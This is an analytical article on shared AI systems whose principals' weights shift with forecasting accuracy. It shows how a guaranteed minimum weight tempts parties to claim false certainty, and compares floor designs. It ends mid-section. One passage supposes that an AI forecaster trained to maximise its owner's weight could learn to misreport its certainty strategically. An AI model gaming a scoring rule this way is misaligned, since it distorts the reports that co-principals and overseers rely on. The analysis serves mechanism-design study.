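# Moral hazard from guaranteed minimum influence in jointly controlled AI

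## How do several parties share one AI, and why guarantee any of them a minimum say?

A jointly controlled AI acts for several parties at once, called its principals. A family might share a household robot, a group of companies might run a common security service, and two states might build one powerful system together instead of racing to build rival ones. When principals want different things, the AI needs a rule for how much priority to give each of them. One rule with a strong mathematical argument behind it gives more priority to the principals whose predictions come true, but it can leave a principal who keeps predicting badly with almost no say. The parties might therefore agree to guarantee everyone a minimum say. That guarantee creates moral hazard, a problem familiar from insurance and banking, in which a party that cannot lose much has less reason to be careful.

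Few people have written about this exact combination. Most of what we can say about it comes from short calculations and from neighbouring fields, mainly online learning (the study of algorithms that learn from a stream of outcomes), mechanism design (the study of rules that self-interested people will follow), finance and elections.

### Fixed weights and shared beliefs

The usual starting point is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities. A principal's utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for that principal. A principal's weight is the share of priority the AI gives to that principal's interests, and the weights sum to 1. With two principals, the AI picks the action that maximizes w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utilities and w₁ and w₂ are their weights.

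Recent work on AI agents that serve several principals mostly gives each principal's payoff a fixed weight. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) models one agent whose principals discount the future at different rates. It adds up their payoffs, and a designer can weight them unequally by scaling a principal's rewards. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of sum for an assistant with many users. Someone outside the system sets the weights in advance, for instance because a chief executive outranks an engineer. Current models struggle even with fixed priorities. Most assistants are trained on the assumption of a single user, and when Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models, leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable once users' aims conflicted.

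The classic defence of fixed weights comes from the economist John Harsanyi. A policy (a full plan for what the AI will do in any situation) is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would do better for one principal without doing worse for another. Harsanyi showed that when the principals agree about how likely each outcome is under every policy, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. The principals still have to bargain over the weights. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a policy serving only the first principal is also Pareto-optimal. Two nations would be unlikely to agree to such a policy.

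### What happens when the principals disagree about the facts

Shared beliefs are a lot to ask of two states, or even of two colleagues. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, dropped the assumption and proved a more general theorem. For principals with different beliefs, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some choice of starting weights, it does two things at every step. It uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate how good an action would be for that principal. And it multiplies each starting weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to everything the AI has observed so far, taking the AI's own actions as given. After rescaling, so that the weights sum to 1 again, the second part becomes an update that runs once per observation:

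new weight = (old weight × probability the principal gave to what happened) ÷ (the sum of that product over all principals)

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the rule in essentially this form. Harsanyi's result is the special case in which all parties agree on the probability of every observation. The multipliers are then all equal, so the weights keep their initial values.

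The proof is mostly geometry. Because the AI may choose at random between policies, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex shape. Each point on the outer edge of that shape maximises some weighted sum of the two principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs. A single decision-maker would maximise the same sum if a hidden toss of a weighted coin had decided which of two worlds is real. In one, the world works as the first principal believes and only the first principal's utility counts; in the other, the same holds for the second. The decision-maker would update the odds on the coin by Bayes' rule as evidence came in, and those updated odds are the shifting weights. Critch calls the coin a fiction, and the proof does not imply that a good forecaster's aims are worthier than a bad forecaster's.

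Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split the cake equally between them or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, and Bob thinks the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20 for certain. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob expects the same by his own probabilities. Both therefore prefer the second plan, in which they bet the cake on its colour.

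No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). So whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Alice when r is above 2/3, gives it all to Bob when r is below 1/3, and halves it in between. Updating the weights after the robot sees the cake does produce the policy. If both principals start at 1/2, seeing a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, which is above 2/3, and seeing a green one lowers it to 0.1, which is below 1/3. Critch describes such a policy as a bet-settling device, which keeps settling small bets about what the AI will observe until no bet remains that both sides would want.

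Alice and Bob cannot both be right to expect 27 from the bet, though. Their actual expected shares add up to 30 whatever the chance of red, compared with 40 if the robot halves the cake. They agree to the bet only because they disagree about the colour. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), a study of how groups should decide when their members hold different beliefs, calls such consensus spurious unanimity because it rests on disagreements in both tastes and beliefs.

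### How a weight collapses

The cake comes once. An AI in service observes something all the time, and the rule settles a bet on each observation.

Suppose that in every round the AI sees whether a shipment arrives on time. Alice always gives this a probability of 80% and Bob always gives it 40%. They start with equal weights, and over ten rounds eight shipments arrive on time and two are late. Each punctual shipment doubles Alice's weight relative to Bob's (80 against 40), and each late one cuts it to a third (20 against 60). The update then gives these figures:

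| Round | Shipment | Alice's weight | Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | on time | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 2 | on time | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | on time | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| 4 | late | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| 5 | on time | 84.2% | 15.8% |
| 6 | on time | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| 7 | on time | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 8 | late | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| 9 | on time | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| 10 | on time | 96.6% | 3.4% |

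Another ten rounds like these would leave Bob with about 0.12%. This is weight collapse, the fall of a principal's weight towards zero after repeated bad predictions. It happens even though Bob gains weight in both rounds with late shipments and makes no extreme predictions. Being worse than Alice overall is enough, because the update multiplies the weights and small differences compound. If he had given a punctual shipment zero probability, the first one would have multiplied his weight by zero, and no later success could have restored it.

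Desai and colleagues also built a small agent to observe the effect. According to a referee report published with the paper by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, the agent moves on a grid and each of two principals wants it to reach a different cell. One principal believes that the agent's moves follow fixed rules, and the other believes that they are random. The agent came to favour the principal whose model fitted what it observed. This result follows from the theorem, so the experiment is more of a demonstration than a test. Another referee wanted more and harder environments.

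### Critch's own doubts

Critch does not read the theorem as advice. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, he said that the result is not normative and that he expects many bad outcomes from the process it describes.

Critch cares about Pareto-optimality because a party will join a shared project only if the plan looks better than what it would do on its own, which negotiators call its best alternative. A plan that leaves some mutual gain unclaimed may needlessly look worse than that alternative, and then the party walks away. When the project is a powerful AI, Critch fears that walking away could lead to fragmentation or even war. So a plan that looks as good as possible to everyone at the moment of signing is valuable.

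But the deal may look good to some of them because their beliefs are wrong. In Critch's hypothetical example, Filan knows that the software recording their interview protects privacy poorly, and Critch agrees to use it without knowing this. The deal appeals to Critch because of his mistake, and it later harms him. An AI that follows the theorem repeats this at every step for as long as it runs, and the weight of a principal with very inaccurate beliefs "goes down and down and down". Critch sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and he said he did not yet know the right way to balance them.

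Filan pointed out that the stock market also rewards people for knowing more, and it seems stable enough. Critch agreed that such rewards encourage people to get better at predicting, but objected that the market also gives more resources to institutions already rich enough to predict well, and leaves out people who have no such institution behind them. In a shared AI, if more accurate principals get more weight, and accuracy depends on money spent on forecasting, the principals with the most resources will tend to end up controlling the AI.

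A second objection is to Critch and Russell's assumption that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In the interview, Critch doubted that people ever fully reach that point, because in his experience a longer conversation always turns up some confusion or missing information. If so, the AI will settle some bets that one side would have refused after talking longer. One of the NeurIPS referees added that principals may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work. The same referee doubted that people would accept the bargain, since they often seem to prefer a fairer deal to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them.

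### Why the parties might want a floor

A floor is a guaranteed minimum weight for a principal. With a floor of 5%, Bob's weight would have stopped falling in round seven.

There are three main reasons to guarantee a minimum say. The first is fairness to parties who were mistaken. Bob's poor shipment forecasts are evidence about his judgement, but they have no obvious bearing on how much his interests should matter. The second is to keep the parties in the agreement. Critch and Russell note that contracts of this kind help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the implicit bets have been settled. A party with a weight of 0.12% has little reason to do so, and it may still be able to do a great deal of damage if it leaves. The third is recovery when the world changes. A party that was wrong for years may be the one whose beliefs fit the new conditions, but under the bare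 rule its old record keeps its weight low for a very long time.

Suppose the shipments run as before for 100 rounds, and then conditions change so that only 40% arrive on time, as Bob has said all along. Under the bare rule, Bob needs nearly ninety more rounds, on average, to get back to equal weight with Alice. Starting from a 5% floor, he needs about eight.

The second reason has practical relevance for states. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to build AGI (AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can). The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, to stop the United States from seizing the system for itself. If such a project also adopted an agreement that adjusted members' weights according to their accuracy, a founding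 member whose weight had collapsed would still have access to the kill switches. It seems prudent to leave that member some influence, so that it has something to lose by using them.

A floor can be a loss by the theorem's own standard, as the cake example shows. If each principal has a floor above 1/3, neither weight can exceed 2/3, so the robot always halves the cake. Alice and Bob then each expect 20 instead of the 27 they expected from the bet, and when they signed, both would say the floor had made them worse off. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would say the floor had helped them both, because by that estimate the bet was worth only 15 to each. Whether a floor hurts or helps the principals therefore depends on whose beliefs one uses to judge it.

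### What exists so far

Nobody has reported a widely used AI that runs this kind of agreement, in which the weights on the principals' interests change with the accuracy of their predictions. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 are similar in some respects.

Under the Forethought plan, members jointly control the AI, but their votes are based on equity and don't depend on how accurate their forecasts are. The United States holds 52% of the equity, the other founding members together hold 15%, and later members can buy 23% in stages. The remaining 10% goes to countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares per country and half by population. The equal shares are a kind of guaranteed minimum, although a country keeps its share only if it doesn't train frontier models without permission or attack members.

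Other designs tie influence to accuracy, and some also set a floor, but they pool judgements. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a protocol in which AI agents vote on what to admit to a shared knowledge base. An agent's voting weight grows with its track record, between a minimum that preserves some influence for every agent and a maximum that prevents any from dominating. Old records also fade, which gives agents another way to recover influence besides the floor. In simulations with 100 agents, the protocol beat a simple majority vote, with a precision of 0.826 against 0.791 under moderate adversity, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum. *Fortytwo* (2025), a design for a network of AI nodes that rank answers, likewise adjusts each node's reputation after every round between a set minimum and maximum. *Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues,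 2026) shifts influence towards simulated agents whose past choices later gained public support. It reports that its populations returned to the truth faster than under voting or staking, even when most agents started out wrong.

When agents pool judgements in a knowledge base, their influence determines which claims the group accepts, and an agent may have no stake in the answer. Sharing control of an AI is different because weight determines whose interests the system serves. Every principal therefore wants more weight for its own sake, and has a motive to distort its predictions if that would increase its weight.

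### What the floor does to incentives

One of the NeurIPS referees praised the bare rule, which has no floor, because it gives principals an interest in handing over a model that fits reality, which in the referee's view "eliminates the problem of cheating". Critch had been more cautious a year earlier. He listed honest reporting as an open problem and noted that players may have reasons to misstate both their beliefs and their outside options. The referee's verdict is probably too strong, since nobody has shown that honesty is every principal's best strategy. But it is partly right, because under the bare rule a principal loses weight for a bad claim as surely as it gains weight for a good one, and it loses all its weight if it declares the truth impossible.

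A floor removes part of that penalty. This creates moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. The standard case is the driver who parks carelessly because the insurer will pay for a stolen car. In a shared AI, a principal risks weight by making a reckless claim, one more extreme than their own evidence supports. Once Bob is at a floor of 5%, a wrong claim leaves him at 5%, however extreme it was. A correct claim still raises his weight, and a more extreme one raises it further. The floor therefore limits his losses but not his gains, at least if the agreement enforces it in the simplest way, by topping up his weight whenever it drops below the minimum. Since the weights sum to 1, every top-up after a bad claim comes out of Alice's share, and so does whatever Bob gains from a lucky one.

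## What does a party at its minimum gain by claiming certainty?

The theorem behind the shifting weights assumes that each principal's beliefs are a complete model of the world, fixed when the AI is built and known to everyone. The AI can therefore work out what probability a principal gave to any later observation without asking, so the principals have no opportunity to answer strategically. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical and leave removing it to future work. A working system would have to ask the principals every round, because nobody can write down in advance a probability for everything an AI might see. By then each party knows its current weight and can choose its answer accordingly.

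*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) studies this problem for experts who advise a learning algorithm. Each expert has a private belief, may report anything, and cares about the weight the algorithm assigns. An update rule is incentive-compatible if an expert can never do better than by reporting the true belief. A rule with a clipped floor, which raises any weight below the minimum back up to it, is not incentive-compatible, and the failure is clearest when an expert's weight is at the minimum.

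### A bet that cannot lose

Suppose Bob's weight is at its floor e and Alice holds the other 1 − e. Both know that the true probability of some event is p, and Alice reports p. If Bob also reports p, the update multiplies both weights by the same number, so he stays at e whether or not the event happens.

Now suppose that Bob claims the event is certain. If it happens, the update multiplies his weight by 1 and Alice's by p, so his share becomes e ÷ (e + (1 − e)p). If it doesn't happen, the update multiplies his weight by zero and the floor lifts it back to e. On average he gets

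expected weight = p × e ÷ (e + (1 − e)p) + (1 − p) × e

and subtracting the e he would have had by being honest leaves

expected gain = e(1 − e)p(1 − p) ÷ (e + (1 − e)p)

Bob's expected gain in weight is above zero for every floor and every probability strictly between 0 and 1. For example, with a floor of 0.1 and an event that has a 10% chance, his weight rises to 0.526 if he is right and stays at 0.1 if he is wrong, so his expected weight is 0.143.

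Bob has no information here that Alice lacks, so his gain comes entirely from the floor. The floor gives him a free option, a bet whose gains he keeps and whose losses he doesn't bear. The false claim never leaves him with less weight than honesty would and sometimes leaves him with much more, so he will prefer it whatever his attitude to risk, as long as he prefers more weight to less.

The less likely the event Bob claims is certain, the more weight he gains if it happens, but the less often it happens. His expected gain is largest when the event's probability is p = √e ÷ (1 + √e), where e is the floor. For a floor of 0.1, this is about 24%. A correct claim then raises his weight to 0.316, and his expected weight is 0.152, about 50% more than he would get by reporting honestly. With a floor of 0.01, the best event has a 9% chance, and the expected gain is 82% of the floor. A lower floor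 therefore makes the expected gain smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the weight the party already has.

Bob gains most from claiming certainty when he contradicts the others. If he had declared the 10% event impossible instead of certain, he would have been right nine times in ten, but his expected gain would have been only 0.009 rather than 0.043. Even if he does know something, the floor gives him no reason to report it accurately. Suppose that Alice reports 10% and Bob believes 30%. If the event happens, an honest report raises his influence to 0.25 and a claim of certainty raises it to 0.526. If it doesn't happen, he has 0.1 either way. He does better to claim certainty whether he believes 30% or 90%, so the AI can learn very little from his claim about what he thinks.

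Bob can also try again. If each round brings a new event with a 10% chance, falsely claiming certainty in ten rounds gives him a 65% chance of reaching 0.526 at least once.

### How far from the floor does the temptation reach?

A party above its floor risks losing weight if it claims certainty. Suppose that Bob's weight is 0.3 and the event is a fair coin toss. If he claims certainty, his weight rises to 0.462 when he is right and falls to the floor when he is wrong. His expected weight is therefore 0.281 with a floor of 0.1, which is less than he started with, but 0.306 with a floor of 0.15, which is more.

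The next table gives the results of other claims with the higher floor.

| Bob's stated probability | Weight if it happens | Weight if it doesn't | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 60% | 0.340 | 0.255 | 0.297 |
| 80% | 0.407 | 0.150 | 0.278 |
| 90% | 0.435 | 0.150 | 0.293 |
| 100% | 0.462 | 0.150 | 0.306 |

For a party in Bob's position, a moderate exaggeration is worse than either honesty or claiming certainty. If he claims 60% and is wrong, he bears the whole loss himself. At 80%, a wrong claim would take him just below the floor, so the guarantee barely helps him. Beyond that point, a bolder claim loses him no more influence if he is wrong and still gains him more if he is right.

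In general, claiming certainty from a weight w raises expected weight only if

e > w² ÷ (w + (1 − w)p)

The right-hand side is smallest when the event is nearly certain, where it approaches w². So a party whose weight is above the square root of its floor can't gain on average from a false claim in a single round. For a floor of 0.1, that limit is 0.316. If Bob's weight has just jumped to 0.526, it is well above the limit, so honesty is again his best choice in the next round.

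A party that looks further ahead is tempted in a wider range of cases, because once it falls to its minimum, later bets can't lower its influence any further. If Bob expects one more round after this one, with the 24% event that suits him best, falling to the minimum is worth 0.152 to him instead of 0.1. The limit then rises to about 0.39.

### The floor as a put option

Finance has a standard way to value such a guarantee. Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, treated deposit insurance as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price however far its value has fallen. Acker and Jacewitz, in *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, explain the idea and apply it to stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar or another asset. If a bank fails with assets worth less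 than its deposits, the insurer pays the difference. The guarantee is worth more when the bank's assets fluctuate more or when the bank has a smaller capital buffer, which is the amount its assets can lose before they no longer cover its debts.

A clipped floor raises Bob's weight to e whenever it would otherwise fall below e. Bolder claims make his weight fluctuate more, and the further above the floor he starts, the further his weight must fall before the floor helps him. Each of the earlier results combines a loss from the false claim with a gain from the floor. Without a floor, Bob's false certainty about the 10% event would cut his expected weight from 0.1 to 0.053. The floor gives him back 0.1 in nine cases out of ten, which adds 0.09 on average and brings his expected weight to 0.143. At a weight of 0.3, false certainty about the coin toss lowers his expected weight by 0.069 before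 the floor is applied. A floor of 0.1 adds back 0.05 on average, which doesn't cover the loss, while a floor of 0.15 adds back 0.075, which does.

The floor is more generous than deposit insurance in two ways. A failed bank in Merton's model is dissolved after the insurer pays its depositors, whereas Bob gets his weight back and can make another claim in the next round. Banks also pay premiums for their insurance, while Bob gets a plain clipped floor without giving up anything in return. Acker and Jacewitz put the premiums of the main US deposit insurer at between 2.5 and 42 cents a year per $100 of the sum on which it charges banks.

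Economists call the resulting behaviour gambling for resurrection. A firm close to failure takes a large risk because success would save it and its creditors would bear most of any further loss. *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* shows that, in theory, even a risk-averse firm always takes more risk when its liability is limited, and that below a certain value it puts as much as it can into the risky project. Bob's table shows the same jump from caution to all-or-nothing. Real firms may be more careful. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that distressed US banks reduced their risk.

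The same arithmetic applies to software agents. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an AI agent that must stop when its budget reaches zero and never bears a loss larger than its budget. In the paper's example, an assistant can give a moderate answer or a very detailed one. The moderate answer has an expected reward of 7, while the detailed one has only 4.5 because it carries a 5% risk of losing 100. But if the assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left, it can lose at most 10. This raises the expected reward to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant picks the detailed one.

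The agent described by Jarne Ornia and colleagues also has a reason to be cautious when more rounds remain, because running out of budget ends its chance of future rewards. A party at its guaranteed minimum has no such reason, since it stays in the agreement no matter how badly it predicts.

### Is honesty the best policy without a floor?

If the others report what a party itself believes, the party lowers its expected weight by reporting anything else. Suppose everyone believes the probability is p, but Bob reports some other number q. His weight relative to Alice's is multiplied by q ÷ p if the event happens and by (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p) if it doesn't. Weighted by the probabilities p and 1 − p, these two multipliers average 1 whatever q he chooses. But because his share of the total weight can't exceed 1, it grows more slowly as the multiplier rises, so a rise in the multiplier adds less to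 his share than an equal fall takes away.

The result is fragile, though, because it requires the parties to agree, and the weights only change when they disagree. Suppose Bob believes 50% and Alice reports 40%. To maximize his expected weight, by his own estimate, Bob should report 56% if his weight is 0.3 and 89% if it is 0.1. If his weight is below about 0.08, he should claim certainty. All of this holds even without a floor.

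The incentive comes from rescaling the weights to sum to 1. When something happens that Alice thought unlikely, her weight shrinks, so the total is smaller and Bob's remaining weight is a larger share of it. Bob therefore gains by putting extra probability on the outcomes Alice thinks unlikely. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, found the same effect in a standard learning rule that scores forecasts by squared error. An expert who believes 50% while all the others report 0% gets more expected weight in the next round by reporting something above 50%. They argue that an expert's share matters rather than its raw weight, since doubling everybody's raw weight would leave everybody's influence unchanged.

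Even without a floor, a party that wants as much weight as possible on average can gain by cheating, contrary to what the NeurIPS referee thought. The floor increases that gain. Suppose Bob has a weight of 0.05 and still believes 50% where Alice believes 40%. Claiming certainty instead of reporting honestly gains him about 0.006 of extra weight without a floor, and about 0.027, more than four times as much, with a floor of 0.05.

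### What is weight worth to a party?

When a party is away from the floor, the answer changes if it wants something other than the highest average weight. One alternative comes from the bare rule. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study a market in which every trader bets by the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. They show that money in this market moves between traders by Bayes' rule, just as weight moves between the principals of the shared AI.

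We can therefore read each stated probability as a bet. A party that reports what it believes makes the bet a Kelly bettor would make, and a party that claims certainty stakes everything it has. A trader who wants the most money on average also stakes everything on any favourable bet. In "Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility", the AI safety researcher Abram Demski gives the example of a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning. Such a trader stakes everything every round, although ruin is almost certain after a few rounds.

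If a party values weight logarithmically, each halving is equally bad and a weight of zero is infinitely bad. Falsely claiming certainty then risks an infinite loss, which no possible gain can offset. If Bob values the logarithm of the ratio of his weight to Alice's, he does best to report his true belief, whatever she reports. If he values the logarithm of his own weight, his best report is close to his true belief. For example, with a weight of 0.3 and a belief of 50% against Alice's 40%, he would report about 48%.

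A floor makes the infinite loss finite. At a weight of 0.3, Bob would claim certainty about the coin toss with any floor above 0.195 if he has logarithmic values, or above 0.138 if he only wants the highest average weight. Caution of this kind therefore narrows the range in which Bob gains from false claims, but it doesn't deter them once he is at the floor, because his weight can't fall any further.

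In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* (2021), a post about Critch's theorem, Demski doubts that a party would value weight logarithmically. A small change in weight often makes no difference to what the AI does, but at some tipping point the AI's whole plan changes. In the cake example, nothing changes for Alice while her weight moves between 1/3 and 2/3. A selfish party would care a great deal about bets that could carry it across such a point and be indifferent to the rest. Yet under the theorem, everybody bets by one simple formula that ignores the tipping points. Demski concludes that betting this way makes sense for the group, but not necessarily for each member, and calls the bets altruistic.

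A commenter on the post disagreed, using the cake example. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from betting the cake on its colour. If half a cake were worth more than 27 to each of them, both would selfishly refuse the bet. The updated weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would make the robot halve the cake at exactly the same threshold. On this view weight isn't like money, because the 0.1 that the loser keeps is of no use in itself. It only reflects how badly the loser was willing to be treated in a case they thought unlikely.

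The commenter seems right about why selfish parties would sign the agreement, but the argument takes their beliefs as given. Once they have signed and the AI asks Bob for a probability, he is choosing a number to report rather than a plan that Alice must also accept. He can use Demski's tipping points to work out which numbers are worth reporting.

Suppose Bob cares only about one decision the AI is about to make, and he gets his way only if his weight is above a half. He has 0.3, and there is no floor. If he and Alice agree on the odds and he reports honestly, he stays at 0.3 and loses the decision. If he instead claims to be certain that an event with a 42% chance will happen, his weight rises to 0.505 if it does and falls to zero if it doesn't. He should take the gamble, because it gives him a 42% chance of winning the decision. Demski gives the simpler example of a traveller who has $2.50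 and needs $5 for the bus. A fair double-or-nothing bet has no expected profit, but it gives the traveller a chance of getting home.

*Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* recounts a result of Dubins and Savage that shows the same pattern in gambling. A player who wants to reach a fixed target in a game with odds against them does best by staking everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Dubins and Savage called this strategy bold play. Smaller bets mean playing more rounds at unfavourable odds.

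A floor gives a party that loses its gamble another chance to gain a majority. If Bob loses and the floor leaves him with 0.1 of the influence, he can try again before the next decision by claiming certainty about an event that has up to an 11% chance. A party just above the majority threshold, however, has good reason to avoid risky claims. Nobody gains by lying where floors are high enough to fix the AI's decision, as with floors above 1/3 in the cake example.

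### Sincere overconfidence

A party at its minimum that keeps claiming certainty may simply believe what it says. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention ProbabilitySports, an online prediction contest in which the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of participants, who would have scored better by copying it than by trusting their own judgement. People can be overconfident in this way without a guaranteed minimum. Such overconfidence is probably common among parties at their minimum, since bad predictions brought them there.

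If a party exaggerates its certainty because the guaranteed minimum limits its losses, its claims should become more extreme when its weight is near that minimum and more careful after a win raises its weight. A sincerely overconfident party should make much the same claims at any weight. The other parties could look for this difference over enough rounds, but they couldn't detect it from a single claim.

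The floor also causes trouble when a party is sincere, because it weakens the pressure to improve. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe how a bettor who doubts their own judgement can stake only a fraction of the amount given by the Kelly criterion. This has the same effect as moving their belief part of the way towards the probability implied by the market's odds. If Bob believes 40%, the market's odds imply 80%, and he stakes half the usual amount, he bets as if he believed 60%. Without the floor, he has a strong reason to learn to do this, because his weight keeps falling until he does. Once he reaches the floor, further mistakes no longer reduce his weight, so he loses that reason to learn.

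A party may also claim certainty without intending to deceive. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) calls any report that gets the best score "strategic", whether or not anyone means to game the system. In its model, two forecasters have correlated beliefs, and the true probability is the average of those beliefs. Each forecaster scores best by reporting something other than its own belief, because the other's belief also carries information. This could be called sensible updating instead of misreporting, but the distinction between strategy and intent is useful if principals hand their forecasting to AI models. A model trained to maximise its owner's weight would be rewarded for claiming certainty when that weight is at its minimum. It could learn to do so without anyone having decided to lie, and rules that punish only deliberate deception would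 not cover this.

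## Does the danger depend on how the minimum is built?

The free option comes from the clipped floor, which raises a weight only after it has fallen below the minimum. Fixed share and the ring-fenced floor can guarantee the same minimum without creating that option, because they give each party its guaranteed part whatever it reports.

### Three ways to guarantee 10%

Let u be the weight that the bare rule would give a party after a round. With a clipped floor of e,

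new weight = u if u is at least e, and e otherwise

The other parties' weights shrink to make room. In *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*, Herbster and Warmuth (2001) developed the general method, which moves the weights back into a permitted region at the end of every round.

Fixed share comes from earlier work by the same two researchers. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, wanted an algorithm that could follow the best forecaster even when the best one changes. Every round, the rule takes a fraction α of everybody's weight and divides it equally among the K parties:

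new weight = α/K + (1 − α)u

Nobody can fall below α/K. The whole weight, including the part just handed out, then goes into the next round's update.

A ring-fenced floor keeps two accounts. Each party owns a fixed weight f that no prediction can touch, and the parties compete for the rest. If v is a party's share of that contested part, then

weight = f + (1 − Kf)v

and the bare rule updates only v.

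Suppose Bob has a weight of 0.2, Alice has 0.8, and each design guarantees a minimum of 0.1. With two parties, this requires α = 0.2 for the fixed share and f = 0.1 for the ring-fenced floor. Under the ring-fenced floor, Bob's v is then 0.125. The next event is a fair coin toss, and Alice reports a 50% chance of heads. Bob can report the same or falsely claim to be certain of heads.

| Design | Weight if honest | False certainty, heads | False certainty, tails | Expected weight from false certainty |
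|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped floor | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.217 |
| Fixed share | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.100 | 0.233 |
| Ring-fenced floor | 0.200 | 0.278 | 0.100 | 0.189 |

A wrong claim leaves Bob with 0.1 in all three cases, but lying raises his expected weight only under the clipped floor. Before any top-up, lying cuts his expected weight from 0.2 to 0.167. The clipped floor adds 0.1 only if he lies and loses, which more than makes up for the cut. Fixed share gives him the same 0.1 whatever happens, so lying only lowers the expected value of the rest of his weight.

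For any minimum set by fixed share or ring-fencing, a party's weight is a constant plus a positive multiple of its weight under the bare rule, so the same report maximises its expected weight with or without the minimum. Under the bare rule, an honest report is best when the others report what the party itself believes. Honesty therefore remains best under both designs, even for a party that plans many rounds ahead, as long as it expects to keep agreeing with the others. Under a clipped floor, planning ahead increases the temptation to misreport.

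### Does the safer design cost anything?

Clipping doesn't make up for its bad incentives by learning better. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) analyses clipping and fixed share together and proves nearly the same performance guarantee for both, slightly better for fixed share. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) gives one worst-case rate for both. Both papers assume honest forecasters, for whom the choice between the two methods hardly matters.

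Fixed share has a drawback when the minimum is high. In the table, Bob's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.26 although he has predicted no better than Alice. If the two keep agreeing, it reaches about 0.47 after ten rounds, because each round removes a fifth of the gap between them. Old records therefore lose their effect quickly. The rule must also redistribute more weight when there are more parties. To guarantee 10% to each of five parties, it has to redistribute half of all weight every round. In *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, Robinson and Herbster give a related reason to prefer projection, the method behind clipping, over sharing. Changing the weights can cost money, as when an investor pays to rebalance a portfolio. A shared AI would have a similar problem if it kept revising its plans because the weights had drifted.

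Ring-fencing avoids the drift because v doesn't change when the parties agree. But if Bob once gives zero probability to something that happens, his v falls to zero and the bare rule can never raise it again. His influence then stays at 0.1 whatever he reports, so the AI has no reason to trust his reports. Under fixed share, a losing party always has something to lose. If Bob starts a round at 0.1 and agrees with Alice, his influence rises to 0.18, whereas if he falsely claims that a 10% event is certain, his expected influence is 0.142.

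### What happens when the parties disagree

Under both designs, a party can still gain by exaggerating when its beliefs differ from the others', as it can under the bare rule. Suppose Bob, still at 0.2, believes 50% and Alice reports 40%. The table shows his best report for two ways of valuing weight.

| Design | Bob wants the most weight on average | Bob values weight logarithmically |
|---|---|---|
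| No minimum | 65% | 48% |
| Clipped floor of 0.1 | 100% | 48% |
| Fixed share | 65% | 51% |
| Ring-fenced floor | 80% | 54% |

If Bob wants the most weight on average, he exaggerates more under ring-fencing than with no minimum. The temptation to exaggerate grows as the weight at stake shrinks, and under ring-fencing he competes with a v of 0.125 instead of a weight of 0.2. But by his own estimate, exaggerating gains him only about 0.004 of weight over an honest report, compared with 0.037 from claiming certainty under the clipped floor.

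The right-hand column shows that fixed share and ring-fencing also make a party with logarithmic values less cautious, because it can no longer lose everything. With a ring-fenced 0.1, false certainty about the coin toss is only as bad for Bob as losing a sixth of his weight for sure. He still prefers honesty when he and Alice agree, but he has less to fear from exaggerating when they don't.

### Making weight follow a proper score

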